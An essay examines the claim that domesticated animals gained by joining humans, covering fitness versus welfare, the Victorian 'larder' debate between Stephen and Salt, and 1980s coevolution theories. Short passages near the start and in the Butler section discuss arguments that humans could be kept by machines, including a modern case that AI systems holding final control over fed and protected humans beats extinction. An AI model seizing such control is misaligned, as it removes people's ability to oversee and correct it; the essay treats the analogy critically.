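# Domestication as an evolutionary bargain: animal numbers, animal welfare and the loss of wild relatives

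## What the bargain claim says and the terms needed to judge it

Leatherbiz's *EU reports fall in cattle herd as global figures grow* cites a United Nations estimate that nearly 1.6 billion cattle were alive in 2024. The aurochs, their wild ox ancestor, has been extinct since 1627. Pigs, chickens and dogs have also multiplied alongside people while many wild species declined, and some writers conclude that these animals did well by joining people. According to this view, called the bargain thesis, the animals gave up freedom, and often died early, in exchange for food, protection and growing numbers.

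In *An Animal's Place*, the American journalist Michael Pollan (2002) gave a plain modern statement of the bargain claim. Pollan wrote that a few opportunistic species found, through Darwinian trial and error, that they were more likely to survive and prosper with humans than alone. Humans gave them food and protection and took milk, eggs and flesh in return. Pollan considered the arrangement a great success for the animals, "at least until our own time", and as evidence compared 10,000 wolves in North America with 50 million dogs. Critics can accept these numbers and still reject the claim. They answer that no animal agreed to anything, that joining people was not the only way to survive, and that a huge population can consist of miserable lives.

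The dispute matters for people because writers since 1863 have applied the same reasoning to humans in the care of machines. The current version of the argument is that a future in which AI systems feed and protect humans but keep final control over them would at least be better than human extinction.

### The aurochs, the wild boar and the red junglefowl

The aurochs was among the largest plant-eaters of the last ten thousand years. Bulls stood up to 1.8 metres at the shoulder, and the species ranged from western Europe and North Africa to India and East Asia. *The Genomic Landscape of Cattle*, a review by Liu, Dao and colleagues (2026), reports that domestic cattle descend from two separate domestications of the aurochs. People in the Near East domesticated humpless cattle about 10,500 years ago, and people in the Indus Valley domesticated humped cattle, or zebu, more than 8,000 years ago.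 The two aurochs populations had split at least 200,000 years earlier.

Pigs descend from the wild boar and chickens from the red junglefowl, a forest bird of southern Asia, and both ancestral species still live in the wild. Of these three farm animals, only cattle have an abundant domestic form and an extinct wild one, so an argument based on the aurochs needs separate evidence before it can be applied to pigs or chickens.

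Today's boar and junglefowl are wild relatives of farm animals but, strictly speaking, not their ancestors, so comparing a hen with a living junglefowl does not directly compare her with her wild ancestor. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) point out in *A universally applicable definition for domestication* that a living wild population has been evolving for just as long as the domestic one since they split. The two may also have kept interbreeding. Pigs in western Eurasia began as Near Eastern boar, then interbred with European boar so much that almost none of their Near Eastern ancestry is left.

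### Domesticating a lineage and taming an animal

Biologists disagree about how to define domestication. This report uses the definition that Lord and colleagues propose, which is the evolution of a nonhuman population in response to an environment that human activity creates. They count a population as domestic once it can no longer sustain itself outside such an environment. Oddly, this includes house sparrows but excludes horses, because herds of horses can sustain themselves without people. The definition is useful here because it leaves out human control and purpose, so it doesn't assume an answer to whether people imposed domestication or animals drifted into it.

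Driscoll, Macdonald and O'Brien (2009), in *From Wild Animals to Domestic Pets, an Evolutionary View of Domestication*, use a narrower definition, on which people influence the animals' choice of mates and the animals inherit their tolerance of humans. They distinguish domestication, which changes a bred lineage genetically and permanently, from taming, which changes one animal's behaviour during its life. A hand-raised cheetah is tame but still a wild animal, while a Spanish fighting bull is domestic but not tame. Driscoll and colleagues also do not count animals as domestic just because they breed in captivity, as tigers and polar bears readily do in zoos.

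One can ask whether a tamed animal is better off than it was before taming, but no single animal goes through domestication. At five years to a generation, roughly two thousand generations of cattle separate the first herds of the Near East from a cow in a modern dairy. Talk of a bargain tends to hide the fact that the animals living with the result are not the early ones, whatever those animals gave up or gained.

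### Fitness and welfare

In biology, fitness is success in leaving descendants or gene copies. Welfare is how well an individual's life goes for that individual. The two often go together in the wild, where a starving or injured animal both suffers and fails to breed, and perhaps this is why people so easily confuse them. They are less closely linked on a farm, because the keeper decides which animals breed. A castrated steer on good pasture will leave no descendants but may have good welfare. A sow that bears litter after litter in a crate too narrow to turn round in has high fitness but very poor welfare.

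In a passage Pollan quotes, Peter Singer, the Australian philosopher who wrote *Animal Liberation* (1975), argues that even an animal that has spent its whole life in a cage feels the need to move, stretch and groom. Evolution gives a reason to expect this. The hen's ancestors had to move about and forage to survive and breed, and the urge can persist in a hen whose feed is delivered by conveyor belt.

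The keeper decides how far such urges go unmet. Javanaud and Poore (2026), in *Defining a Farmed Animal*, say that an animal lives under human control when people largely determine where it can go, which natural behaviours it can express and how well it fares. By that description, a farm can greatly raise or lower welfare without changing the size of its herd.

Pollan calls domestication an instance of mutualism, a word that can also be mistaken for a claim about welfare. Lord and colleagues explain that a relationship is mutualistic when it raises the fitness of both species after all its effects are counted. That is hard to show even for humans. Farming gave people more carbohydrate, but also worse teeth, vitamin deficiencies and new diseases, probably including measles, which seems to have begun as a cattle virus. Even proof that cattle and people are mutualists would concern only how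 many descendants each leaves, so it would not settle whether the cattle have good lives.

### Gene, individual, population, species

Much of the argument depends on what someone means by "cattle" when they say that cattle did well. At the level of genes, the aurochs has not wholly disappeared, but some of its lineages survived much better than others. Liu and colleagues report that the maternal lineage typical of central and northern European aurochs is virtually absent from modern cattle. A paternal lineage, which wild bulls passed on by mating with domestic cows, is still common in northern European herds.

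A population is numerically successful when its headcount, range or total body mass grows. Cattle make up 38 percent of the world's mammals by weight, against 5 percent for all wild mammals, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). A population can grow even if its members live very short lives. The number of chickens alive at one time rose from 14.8 billion in 2000 to 32.2 billion in 2024, according to *Global Poultry Feed Protein Sources*. Pollan puts the life of a chicken reared for meat at eight weeks, so six birds can live one after another within a year while adding only one to the number alive at any time.

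Whether the aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, died out as a species depends on how cattle are classified. Driscoll and colleagues hold that domestic animals are generally not separate species from their wild ancestors, because the two can interbreed. If that is right, the aurochs and the cow belong to one species, which lost its wild form but survives with well over a billion members. Taxonomists who give cattle their own species name describe the same history as the extinction of one species and the spread of another.

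Only individuals have welfare, and a benefit to their species need not reach them. First Things' *Why Animals Came in from the Cold* summarizes the journalist Stephen Budiansky's argument in *The Covenant of the Wild* as saying that even cattle raised for slaughter get "species protection, the survival of their kind" in return. But a steer sent to slaughter does not itself receive that benefit. Pollan is more careful, saying explicitly that chickens depend on their human predators as a species, not as individuals.

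Writers disagree about whether a benefit to a species matters morally. Singer holds that only sentient individuals have interests, and the philosopher Tom Regan denied that species have any moral right to survive. Pollan replies that a species can have an interest in its survival, just as a nation or a corporation can. Even if he is right, this supports little, because a species can survive with far fewer than 32 billion members, and its interest in surviving gives no reason to keep any of them in a cage.

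### Three claims under one name

With these terms in hand, the bargain thesis comes apart into three claims:

1. The animals in some sense chose to live with people.
2. Their alternative was decline or extinction.
3. The result was good for them.

These claims need different evidence. Archaeology and genetics bear on the claim of choice, and population history bears on the claim about the alternative. The claim of benefit needs facts about how animals live and a view of what makes a life go well. The words "in some sense" could also mean several things. A junglefowl that walks into a field to feed makes a choice of a kind. The spread of bolder junglefowl over many generations is a different process, and consent to an exchange would be different from both.

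Each claim can be true while the other two are false. The chicken is close to a case where only the claim about choice is true. According to Lord and colleagues, dry rice farming attracted junglefowl to people, and people did not start eating chickens regularly until more than 500 years later. So the birds came of their own accord. But junglefowl still live in the forest, and the life of a hen in a battery cage is poor evidence that the result was good.

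If hunters captured the last few dozen members of a dying species and bred them in dark pens, it would be true that the alternative was extinction, but the animals would neither have come willingly nor live well. Herders might instead take calves from a thriving wild herd and give them and their descendants long, healthy lives. The result would be good, although the calves had no say and the herd was in no danger.

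Cattle are a mixed case. Liu and colleagues write that their domestication began with the capture of a limited number of wild aurochs, which is evidence against their having chosen it, at least at the start. The later extinction of the aurochs seems to support the claim that the alternative was dying out in the wild, but only in hindsight, because wild aurochs survived for some ten thousand years after the first domestic herds appeared. An animal that stayed wild at the outset was therefore not giving up its line's only chance of survival.

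### Compared with what?

Whether the result was good for the animals depends on the baseline, meaning what their lives are compared with. Suppose a life scores above zero if its good outweighs its bad for the one who lives it (a life worth living), and below zero if the bad outweighs the good. In an invented example, the life of a cow in an ordinary dairy herd scores 2, the life of a wild aurochs scores 3, and the life the same cow would have had on a better farm scores 6. The cow is then worse off than the aurochs and much worse off than she would have been on the better farm, but better off than if she had never lived, provided that never living counts as zero. If the aurochs's life scored only 1, the cow would be better off than the aurochs too. If the cow's own life scored −1, she would be worse off in all three comparisons.

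Pollan presses hardest on the comparison with the wild. He argues that a farm animal's life is short but would be shorter in the wild, and a sheep farmer told him of bears that eat a nursing ewe alive. Singer replies that defenders of slavery said much the same about Africans, and that "the life of freedom is to be preferred". Pollan thinks this misreads chickens, which on a good farm mainly prefer not to be eaten by weasels. But his argument overlooks that a dairy cow turned loose would fare badly partly because domestication has made her dependent. Her prospects in the wild are therefore a poor guide to how an aurochs fared in its own habitat, which nobody measured and nobody can measure now.

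The bargain is much easier to defend when the alternative is never having lived. Singer told Pollan that it is better for animals on a good farm to have lived and died than not to have lived at all. This holds only if the animal's life is worth living, but it applies even to a life barely worth living. Some reject the comparison because, if the cow had never existed, there would be no cow for whom that was worse. Pollan reports that animal rights advocates are untroubled by the thought of a world without pigs because pigs that do not exist cannot be wronged.

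The baseline most relevant to what a keeper should do now is a better farm. Pollan's example is Polyface Farm in Virginia, where cattle graze fresh pasture and hens follow behind them, picking larvae out of the dung. It convinced him that the problem with animal farming is how it is practiced, not the principle. Singer doubted that such farms could work on a large scale, because competition would push owners to cut costs in ways that harm the animals. If Singer is right, only a minority of the world's cows could have this better life.

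For a population, the baseline is often extinction, so the claim that domestication was a benefit depends on whether the animals would otherwise have died out. It also matters whether people made that alternative worse. The philosopher Ned Hettinger, in teaching notes on *An Animal's Place*, observes that dogs outnumber wolves partly because people looked after dogs and partly because people destroyed wolves. Some of the gap between 50 million dogs and 10,000 wolves therefore reflects harm to wolves and cannot also count as a benefit to dogs. The same problem applies to the aurochs, to the extent that hunting and farming caused its extinction. If people were going to take the land regardless, domestication may have been the only way for the line to continue, but that would not show that cattle gained anything compared with a world in which people had left the aurochs room.

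## 1863 to 1914: the first claims that animals gain from being kept, and the first reply

Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* is the first known argument that people would do well as the livestock of machines. *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed it on 13 June 1863 as a letter under the name Cellarius. Butler was twenty-seven and ran sheep in the hills of Canterbury province. He had read *On the Origin of Species* soon after it came out in 1859, and in the letter he applied Darwin's theory to clocks and steam engines.

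Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life descended from the lever. People do for machines what natural selection does for animals, because they keep and improve the ones that serve them. They also keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and Butler expected this power to become for machines what intellect has been for humans. From there the argument runs roughly like this:

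1. Machines will in time surpass people, who will then be to machines what horses and dogs are to people.
2. People on the whole treat their animals with great kindness, and even meat-eating has added more to the animals' happiness than it has taken away.
3. Machines will depend on people as people depend on animals. People will have to feed them, repair them, bury them and deliver their young.
4. Masters treat kindly the creatures they depend on.
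5. So machines will treat people kindly, and since machines cannot eat people, people will probably be better off than in their "present wild state".

Butler never states the fourth step. He writes only that machines will be kind to people, "for their existence is as dependent upon ours" as ours is on the animals. To show how much people depend on animals, he imagines every animal in Great Britain dying while foreign trade stops. Huge numbers of people would die too, and machines would fare as badly or worse without people.

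The example does show dependence, but on a whole population rather than on any particular sheep. A keeper who needs a flock has a reason to keep it numerous and productive, but not necessarily to treat it kindly. A farmer who confines sows in narrow crates also depends on sows for a living. Butler knew that keepers cull animals for the good of a flock. In a dialogue of December 1862, which appears in Butler's *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), one speaker remarks that careful culling improves a mob of sheep. Six months later, Butler promised that people under machine rule would "improve".

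Even so, Butler has no reason to expect any care without the third step, whose most important claim is about reproduction. He first says that the birth of machines will always remain in human hands, but a few lines later he says only that machines depend on people until they develop reproductive organs. He concedes that this may happen, because people would like nothing better, and that machines already help to make machines, though he thinks the day is far off. If it does happen, the comparison with livestock no longer gives machines a motive to keep people, so present-day arguments for AI custody need a different motive.

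After arguing that people would be better off, Butler demanded the destruction of every machine. He added that anyone who called this impossible only proved that human servitude had already begun. These positions don't strictly contradict each other, since a servant can eat better than a free man, but Butler leaves it unclear what is wrong with servitude if the servants are happier.

Butler gave an answer in *Erewhon*, an 1872 novel about a country that has abolished its machinery. The Erewhonian writer whose book led to the abolition accepts that machines will look after people who are useful to them. He expects most people to put up with any arrangement that brings better food and cheaper clothes, but he rejects this one as dishonourable. Learning that his ancestors were not human would destroy his self-respect, and he feels the same horror at the thought that something might surpass his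 descendants. The objection is partly satirical, since Butler's readers had just learned from Darwin that their ancestors were not human. The Erewhonians side with the writer and scrap nearly three centuries of inventions.

### How seriously Butler meant it

Much of the letter is comic. Butler identifies the knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe as a rudimentary organ, and regrets that courtship between steam engines is still remote. In July 1865 he published a second article in *The Press* that called it "a mistake" to treat machines as living things and expect them to triumph over mankind. He now described machines as extra limbs, and a railway train as a giant foot that five hundred people can own at once. But the retraction is hardly more solemn than the letter. It opens with a glass of hot whisky late at night, and its Latin title means something like "drunken night-work".

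The best evidence of how seriously Butler meant the argument is the preface he added to *Erewhon* in June 1872. Some reviewers had read the chapters on machines as mockery of Darwin. Butler denied this and said the chapters were an example of "the specious misuse of analogy", aimed at a different book, which he declined to name. (It was probably Bishop Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion*, a defence of Christianity from 1736.) So he regarded the reasoning as specious, or at least wanted the public to think so. But he also rewrote the letter twice, once for a London paper and once for the novel, which suggests that it was more than a passing joke. In 1901 he recalled that the idea of machines as limbs had led him to a theory he still believed.

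Butler was probably testing how far he could take an analogy, and nobody should cite him as a believer in benevolent machines. His intent doesn't affect whether the argument is good, and other people seriously asserted its premise about meat.

### The pig's interest in bacon

Butler's remark that meat-eating has added to the happiness of animals makes sense only if one counts the animals that exist because people want meat, since a sheep that is already alive gains nothing from being eaten. Read this way, the remark is an early form of the larder argument, which holds that eating animals benefits them because they would never have lived without the demand for meat.

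The encyclopedia article *Replaceability argument* traces a related idea to the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham in 1789. Bentham wrote of the animals people eat that "we are the better for it, and they are never the worse" (quoted in Big Think). He reasoned that animals do not look ahead and so do not dread what is coming. His claim is weaker than the larder argument, which also holds that breeding has given the animal something.

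By the 1890s the stronger claim had become a stock reply to vegetarians. The philosopher D. G. Ritchie used it in 1895 against Henry Salt, an English writer and campaigner who had published *Animals' Rights* three years before. Ritchie asked whether a vegetarian world would contain any sheep or cattle, "well cared for, and guarded against starvation". The best-known version comes from the critic and philosopher Leslie Stephen, in *Social Rights and Duties* (1896). Stephen wrote that no argument for vegetarianism was as weak as the argument from humanity, because "the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon". He added that an entirely Jewish world would have no pigs. Ritchie had already used the line about Jews and pigs and presented it as somebody else's, so it was evidently in circulation before Stephen's book.

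It is hard to find a particular pig that Stephen's sentence is true of. A living pig has no interest in the demand for bacon, since that demand will lead to its slaughter. Pigs not yet conceived have no interests. Perhaps "the pig" means pigs as a kind, but then the kind benefits from the slaughter of its members.

In December 1896, in *The Philosopher and the Pig*, Salt imagined Stephen outside a butcher's shop, congratulating himself on having helped this pig by eating part of the one before it. Salt's joke is right about the economics. Money spent on one pig pays for the next, so the people who can claim to have given a pig its life are the customers who ate earlier pigs, not the ones who eat it.

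Sir Henry Thompson, a surgeon, made the most careful case on Stephen's side in an article of April 1898. He argued that breeding animals for food gives life to millions of creatures able to enjoy it. He added that they live more comfortably than wild animals, with less pain and fewer accidents, and do not foresee their deaths. The comparison with wild animals is independent of the claim about giving life. Salt answered the comparison by citing two naturalists, W. H. Hudson and Alfred Russel Wallace, who believed that wild animals live full and happy lives. Neither side offered measurements.

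### Salt's objection

Salt built on a retort that was older than his own writings. In 1883 Sir Herbert Maxwell told Parliament that a blue rock, the pigeon used in shooting matches, would rather live and be shot at than not live at all. W. E. Forster replied that the House had to consider a blue rock in existence, not one before existence. In *The Sanctity of Life*, his 1898 answer to Thompson, Salt called this reply the key to the whole matter and drew two objections from it.

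One of Salt's objections concerns consent. Thompson had written of life as something that people accept. Salt replied that nobody can accept what they had no chance to refuse, and that consciousness begins only with life. His imaginary pig of 1896 had made the same complaint, that it did not "purchase life on condition of" its own butchery. Butler had already satirised the idea of agreeing to be born. The people of his Erewhon believe that the unborn insist on being born, and they have each baby sign, by proxy, a document that clears its parents of blame. Salt's point is sound and rules out any literal bargain at birth. It does not settle whether life is a benefit, because people can benefit from things they never agreed to, such as a vaccination in infancy.

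The other objection is more fundamental. Salt wrote that we can call an existence good or bad, happy or unhappy, but that "of non-existence we can predicate just this–nothing". The reasoning is that benefiting someone means leaving them better off than they would otherwise have been. If the farmer had not bred the calf, there would have been no calf to be well or badly off, so being bred cannot have left it better off. The invented scores used earlier for the dairy cow gave her life a 2 and never living a zero. If Salt is right, never living has no score, so there is nothing to subtract from the 2.

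Salt at first called the view he was attacking "the metaphysical argument". By 1914 he was calling it the "Logic of the Larder", the title of a short piece in *The Humanities of Diet* (Salt, 1914). In the title essay of the same collection, he used the phrase for the belief that animals would sooner live and be eaten than never live, which he dismissed as "an imaginary ante-natal choice in an imaginary ante-natal condition". He was still making the same case in 1923, in *A Metaphysic of the Larder*, where he found the argument about the pig's interest in pork in an essay by W. R. Inge, the Dean of St Paul's.

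### A life can be good without being better than nothing

A defender of the larder argument can best answer Salt by agreeing that existence is not better for an animal than non-existence, while still holding that the farmer caused something good for it. If a calf grows up on good pasture with its mother and enjoys most of its days, its life is good for it, and the farmer brought that life about. Neither claim depends on a comparison with how the calf would have fared had it never existed.

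Salt could not easily resist this, because he had already granted that an existence can be good or bad. Thirty years later Salt (1928), in *Benevolence to the Non-Existent*, went further and allowed that an animal, once born, may consider itself lucky to have lived, which is almost all a defender needs.

Some philosophers also defend the comparison that Salt thought absurd. The usual worry is that if existing is better for me than not existing, then not existing would have been worse for me, even though there would have been no me. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, in *Better to Be Than Not to Be?*, deny that this follows. They use the fitting-attitudes analysis of value, on which "better" means "fitting to prefer". Roughly, life is better for the calf than no life if someone who cares about the calf for its own sake ought to prefer that it live. Had the calf never existed, there would have been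 nobody to care about in this way, so nothing would have been worse for it. This defence depends on a disputed theory of value, but the simpler answer doesn't need that theory and seems enough to defeat Salt's claim that creating an animal can do nothing for it.

Even if a good life is good for the pig that has it, this does not support Stephen's claim that pigs have an interest in the demand for bacon. If that demand ended, fewer pigs would be born, but a pig that is never born does not exist to miss out on a good life.

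### Breeding a miserable animal

A breeder might plan a strain of bird so heavy that its legs will give way, and each bird will live six weeks in pain. Almost everyone would say that the breeder should not produce it, and that the reason concerns the birds. Both sides have to accommodate this judgement.

The breeder's case is awkward for Salt. If nothing follows from comparing existence with non-existence, he cannot say that the breeder makes the birds worse off by producing them. Nor can he rely on his 1928 claim that our duties to animals begin at their birth, because the breeder does wrong before any bird exists, and would still have done wrong even after nursing every bird devotedly from the moment it hatched. Salt's natural reply is that the birds' lives will be bad, which is reason enough not to start them. But that lets the quality of a future life count in deciding whether to create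 it, and his opponent will ask why a good life should not count in favour.

Salt could reply that misery counts against creating an animal while happiness does not count for it. Many people find this plausible about children. A couple who know that their child would live in agony have a strong reason not to conceive, yet a couple who could have a happy child do no wrong by staying childless. In 1923 Salt quoted lines that could support such a view, in which the Roman poet Lucretius asks what harm there is in never having been born. But the argument that nobody misses out when a happy calf is never conceived also implies that nobody is spared when a suffering bird is never hatched, which weakens the claim that misery counts against creating an animal.

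A better defence looks only at the animals that will exist if the breeder goes ahead. Breeding the crippled bird is wrong because it will have a complaint against the breeder. The contented calf will have no complaint, so breeding it is permissible but earns no credit. But even the contented calf has some bad days, perhaps including castration and the journey to slaughter. Unless the good days can make up for these, breeding the calf is wrong as well. If they can, happiness does count for something, and defenders of this view have to explain why it can cancel a complaint but never give the breeder a reason to breed the calf. Philosophers still disagree about whether anyone has managed this. The New York Review of Books credits Salt with the first serious discussion of the subject, and reports that the philosopher Derek Parfit showed how hard it is to settle whether creating new beings is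 a good thing.

Defenders of the larder argument can account for the crippled birds more easily, since they can say that a bad life is bad for the animal just as a good one is good for it. But if they credit farmers for contented cattle, they must also blame farmers for suffering hens, so the argument can never justify meat-eating in general. It has to be judged farm by farm, and it fails wherever the animals' lives are not worth living. Salt made this point in 1898 when he asked whether force-fed fowls and Strasbourg geese ought to be grateful. He also observed that land under grain and fruit supports far more people than land under cattle. If the aim is to create good lives, an acre of wheat may therefore do better than an acre of bullocks, though that depends on how one adds up welfare across different populations.

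### What the gift of life would excuse

Salt thought that even if the calf's life is good and the farmer deserves some credit for it, anyone who took this to justify killing the calf would have to excuse much else. Fox-hunters argued that foxes survived in England only because hunts preserved them, and vivisectors could say something similar of the animals they bred. Salt added slave-breeders, parents who ill-treat the children they brought into the world, and a people in Peru who, according to an old chronicler, fattened and ate the children of their captives.

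Thompson replied, in effect, that humans foresee death and animals do not. Salt answered with a claim by the Egyptologist Flinders Petrie that people in some countries care little about dying, which was poor evidence even in 1898. Salt's own Peruvian example is a stronger answer. An infant does not foresee its death any more than a lamb does, yet nobody thinks it would be right to breed infants for food, however happy their months of life. So lack of foresight cannot be what makes the killing acceptable.

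The farmer makes two choices, first to breed the calf and later to kill it. By the second choice the calf exists, so its death can be compared with the further years it might have had, and Salt's puzzle about non-existence does not arise. As defenders will point out, the two choices mostly come together, because a farm that never sold an animal for slaughter would soon have no animals. But the same was true of a plantation that bred slaves for sale, and any good in the slaves' lives did not give the owner the right to sell them. The larder argument needs a further premise about why people may do to a calf what they may not do to a child, and neither Stephen's remark about the pig nor Thompson's praise of life supplies one.

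## 1983 to 1992: domestication recast as a successful evolutionary strategy

Stephen and Salt argued over whether a single pig gains by being born. In the 1980s a few biologists and archaeologists gave the bargain thesis its modern form by considering whole populations instead. They treated domestication as two species evolving together, like flowers and the insects that pollinate them, with neither side having to foresee the result. Older accounts had mostly treated it as a human invention, in which somebody saw a use for tame sheep or fatter wheat and set about producing them.

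### Crops that nobody set out to create

David Rindos, an archaeologist at Cornell University, worked this out for plants. His article *Symbiosis, Instability, and the Origins and Spread of Agriculture* (Rindos, Aschmann and colleagues, 1980), published with comments from eight other scholars, described domestication as a mutualism that many animals have formed with plants. In his book *The Origins of Agriculture* (1984), he attacked the "paradigm of consciousness", the insistence that farming must have begun with an intentional change in human behaviour.

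Rindos's account starts with incidental domestication. People gather wild plants and scatter some of the seeds, much as other animals do, and plants that benefit from this become more common where people live. In specialized domestication, people also burn off ground, store seed and plant it, until the plants depend on people for dispersal and people depend on the plants for food. In the last stage, people make fields, weed them and deliberately select seed. Danny Yee (1994), reviewing *The Origins of Agriculture*, reports that the model requires neither intention nor pressure from a growing population, and that its main prediction is that domestication is much older than farming. Yee found the central chapter very hard to follow but was persuaded. Salon (2022) quotes a 2021 article in *New Phytologist* as saying that direct evidence of what early farmers intended "remains elusive" on both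 sides.

Rindos could also explain why farming spread so fast without assuming that it made farmers better off, and they could even have been hungrier than their grandparents. In his account, dependence on crops made communities less stable, so more people moved away and took their crops with them.

Wheat that covers a continent has done as well as wheat can, because plants have no welfare. Cattle and pigs do have welfare, so a theory that works for wheat can explain how they multiplied and still leave out much of what matters to them.

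### Ice Age animals that stayed young

In 1983 Raymond Coppinger, a biologist at Hampshire College in Massachusetts, and Charles Kay Smith, who taught English at the University of Massachusetts, proposed a mechanism for animal domestication based on neoteny, the retention of juvenile traits in adults. *Forever young* (Coppinger and Smith, 1983) describes neoteny as natural selection for mutations in the genes that regulate development. An animal with such mutations matures sexually but never develops the full adult features of its ancestors. It still plays, explores and depends on others as a young animal does, so a change in regulation can produce a whole set of traits at once.

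Coppinger and Smith (1983), in *The Domestication of Evolution*, argued that the Ice Age had favoured such animals. The climate swung repeatedly between glacial and warmer periods. The specialized habits of adult mammals suit a stable environment, so each swing worked against animals that had them and in favour of those that kept the flexibility of youth. These animals also kept a young animal's willingness to depend on others, and they were less particular about which species the others belonged to. Coppinger and Smith included humans among the neotenic species. By the time the last glaciers melted, they argued, people and their future livestock were both ready to form an alliance. They expected it to lead to an "Age of Interdependent Forms", in which species able to live with others would prosper. (In 1996 Coppinger and three colleagues returned to the subject in an article on population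 growth and the demise of nature.)

Coppinger and Smith's boldest claim is that the animals became youthful in the wild, before anyone kept them, and that this made them fit for domestication. The usual evidence doesn't show that. Oxford University Press' *Evolution and Domestication*, a textbook page, cites their work for the link between domestication and juvenile features in adults, and a dog does resemble a young wolf in many ways. But a difference between dogs and wolves presumably arose after their lineages separated, so dogs can't simply have inherited it from the Ice Age ancestor they share with wolves. Coppinger and Smith could reply that only some strains of wolf had become neotenic and that dogs came from those. That reply would need evidence from the bones of Ice Age wolves, since comparing modern dogs with modern wolves can't settle it.

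The palaeontologist Christine Janis, writing in American Scientist (1998), also applied neoteny to horses, but placed it later, after they had begun living with people. Domestic horses have longer legs and more tapered muzzles than Przewalski's horse, a wild relative, and both features suggest retained youth. Janis thought this helped to explain why zebras are hard to tame, although their social system is similar to that of horses. But she added that selection for more juvenile, tractable behaviour needs a long period of association with humans. On this account, people may have done much of the selecting.

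### Reed's partnership, in which people changed first

Charles Reed, who had studied animal remains from early farming sites in Iraq, also saw domestication as a partnership. In *Wild animals ain't so wild, domesticating them not so difficult*, an essay for the Penn Museum's magazine *Expedition*, Reed (1986) called it a cooperative, symbiotic process that had domesticated humans too. He described each partner as "an energy trap for the other", meaning roughly that the herder eats meat the herd has made from grass, and the herd eats food the herder provides.

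Most of the essay is about how tame wild animals can be. In Murchison Falls Park, Uganda, several old male Cape buffalo moved into the yards of the rangers' houses because they found the cut grass better than the natural grass. Boys rode them, and housewives shooed them from the front doors with brooms. In Waterton, Alberta, mule deer cropped the lawns and sheltered from bad weather under porches. Reed thought that most animals flee people because people hunt them, and that many social species had been suited to domestication for millions of years.

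If animals had been willing for that long, their willingness cannot explain why domestication began only near the end of the Ice Age. Reed concluded that human behaviour had to change, because people and animals could only be hunter and hunted while a man's standing came from killing game. Reed suggested that the first dogs came from wolf pups that hunters kept after killing the adults, some of which grew up and bred in camp. The pups in this account are cooperative, but it would be odd to say that they chose to join the people who killed their parents. Cats fit the idea of choice much better, since Reed believed that they followed rodents into Egyptian granaries and that people only tolerated them at first.

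### Budiansky's version

Stephen Budiansky, an editor at *U.S. News & World Report* who also farmed in Maryland, took these ideas to a general audience in *The Covenant of the Wild: Why Animals Chose Domestication*, published in February 1992. The book was a polemic as well as popular science, and *Kirkus Reviews* called it a "stinging response to animal-rights extremists." The review summarized the book's view of domestication as a mutual strategy for survival. One of the book's examples is the reindeer of Lapland, which supply people with meat and get scarce salts by lapping up human urine.

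Budiansky restated the argument in 1997, in the first chapter of *The Nature of Horses* (Simon & Schuster). Long before farming, he argued, evolution had produced a few species that happened to suit human ways. They ate many kinds of food, bred readily, lived in groups, understood signals of dominance and submission, and did not fight much over territory. Relying on the neoteny theory, he argued that Ice Age upheaval and heavy hunting favoured the curious and adaptable among them.

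When people settled down, some of these animals began to hang around the settlements, where they ate the crops and were safer from other predators. People killed and ate some of them, but Budiansky held that for every cow, sheep or horse killed, many more flourished. He compared them with the mice and starlings that move into houses today, and wrote that the ancestors of our livestock "took the initiative. We followed." The less aggressive and more dependent animals did best, as did those that could deflect human aggression by submitting. They therefore lost their defences before people penned them and bred them in captivity, and breeders could work only with traits that evolution had already supplied.

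According to First Things, Budiansky's book describes domesticated animals as "permanent juveniles, dependent on us for care", better adapted to their surroundings than wild animals are to theirs. Their numbers grew while wild species struggled, and Budiansky regarded the decline of the wild species as another in a long history of mass extinctions. He quoted Coppinger as saying that the King of Beasts had been "out-competed by the cooperative strategy of the house cat". This is a strange use of "out-competed", since house cats don't take lions' prey or live on their land. People took the lions' land, and they keep cats because they like them.

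The claim of dependence is also too broad. Pigs, goats and donkeys can manage without people, as horses can. Their large free-living populations thrive despite serious efforts to cull them, and in the United States alone free-living pigs do an estimated $800 million of damage a year.

### Why so few species joined

Budiansky's main evidence that domestication depended on the animals as well as on people is a list of failed attempts. Ancient Egyptians tried to domesticate hyenas, antelope, ibex and gazelles. American Indians kept pet raccoons, bears and moose. None of these became domestic animals, so human will alone cannot have been enough.

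Reed had drawn the opposite conclusion from much the same history. Taming and feeding a new species is a lot of work, and a village that already has sheep, goats, pigs and cattle gains little by adding gazelles, which are still nervous when newly tamed. Egyptian drawings show people leading giraffes by ropes round the animals' necks, and Reed guessed that the giraffes were not worth the trouble. If so, the short list of domestic animals reflects what farmers needed more than which animals were willing.

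Budiansky names foxes among the animals that never became domestic. In a review of *The Covenant of the Wild*, Mike Dickison mentions experiments in which breeders selected foxes for tameness and got startlingly dog-like traits in five generations. He cites the experiments in support of Budiansky's account of neoteny, but they also suggest that people could have domesticated foxes long ago if they had wanted to, which favours Reed. Budiansky is surely right that some species are easier to domesticate than others, but this doesn't show that the easier ones chose domestication.

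Dickison also reports the argument that most domestications took more than a thousand years, which suggests natural selection rather than a breeding plan. The fox experiment gives this some support, since it shows that determined breeders can work much faster. But early herders may not have been determined breeders. If they simply ate the most troublesome animals first, the change could have been just as slow, even in a captive herd.

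### What "chose" can mean

An invented example shows how a population can come to live with people without any animal choosing to. Suppose 1,000 wild cattle live near early villages. Ten tolerate people, 990 are shy, and calves always take after their parents. In each generation, the tolerant line grows by 5% because it feeds on crops and meets fewer predators, while the shy line shrinks by 1%. After *t* generations there are 10 × 1.05^*t* tolerant cattle and 990 × 0.99^*t* shy ones.

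| Generation | Tolerant | Shy | Total | Tolerant share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 990 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 25 | 34 | 770 | 804 | 4% |
| 50 | 115 | 599 | 714 | 16% |
| 75 | 388 | 466 | 854 | 45% |
| 100 | 1,315 | 362 | 1,677 | 78% |

After a hundred generations, or about five hundred years for cattle, the tolerant type has gone from 1 percent of the population to about 78 percent. The shy line has shrunk to about 37 percent of its starting size. No animal has decided anything. A cow born shy stays shy until she dies, and the population changes only because tolerant cows leave more calves. This is the sense in which Budiansky's animals "chose" domestication, and it is a respectable biological idea, but it is not a choice that anyone could hold a cow to. (Whether an animal could be party to a contract in any stronger sense became a separate dispute among philosophers.)

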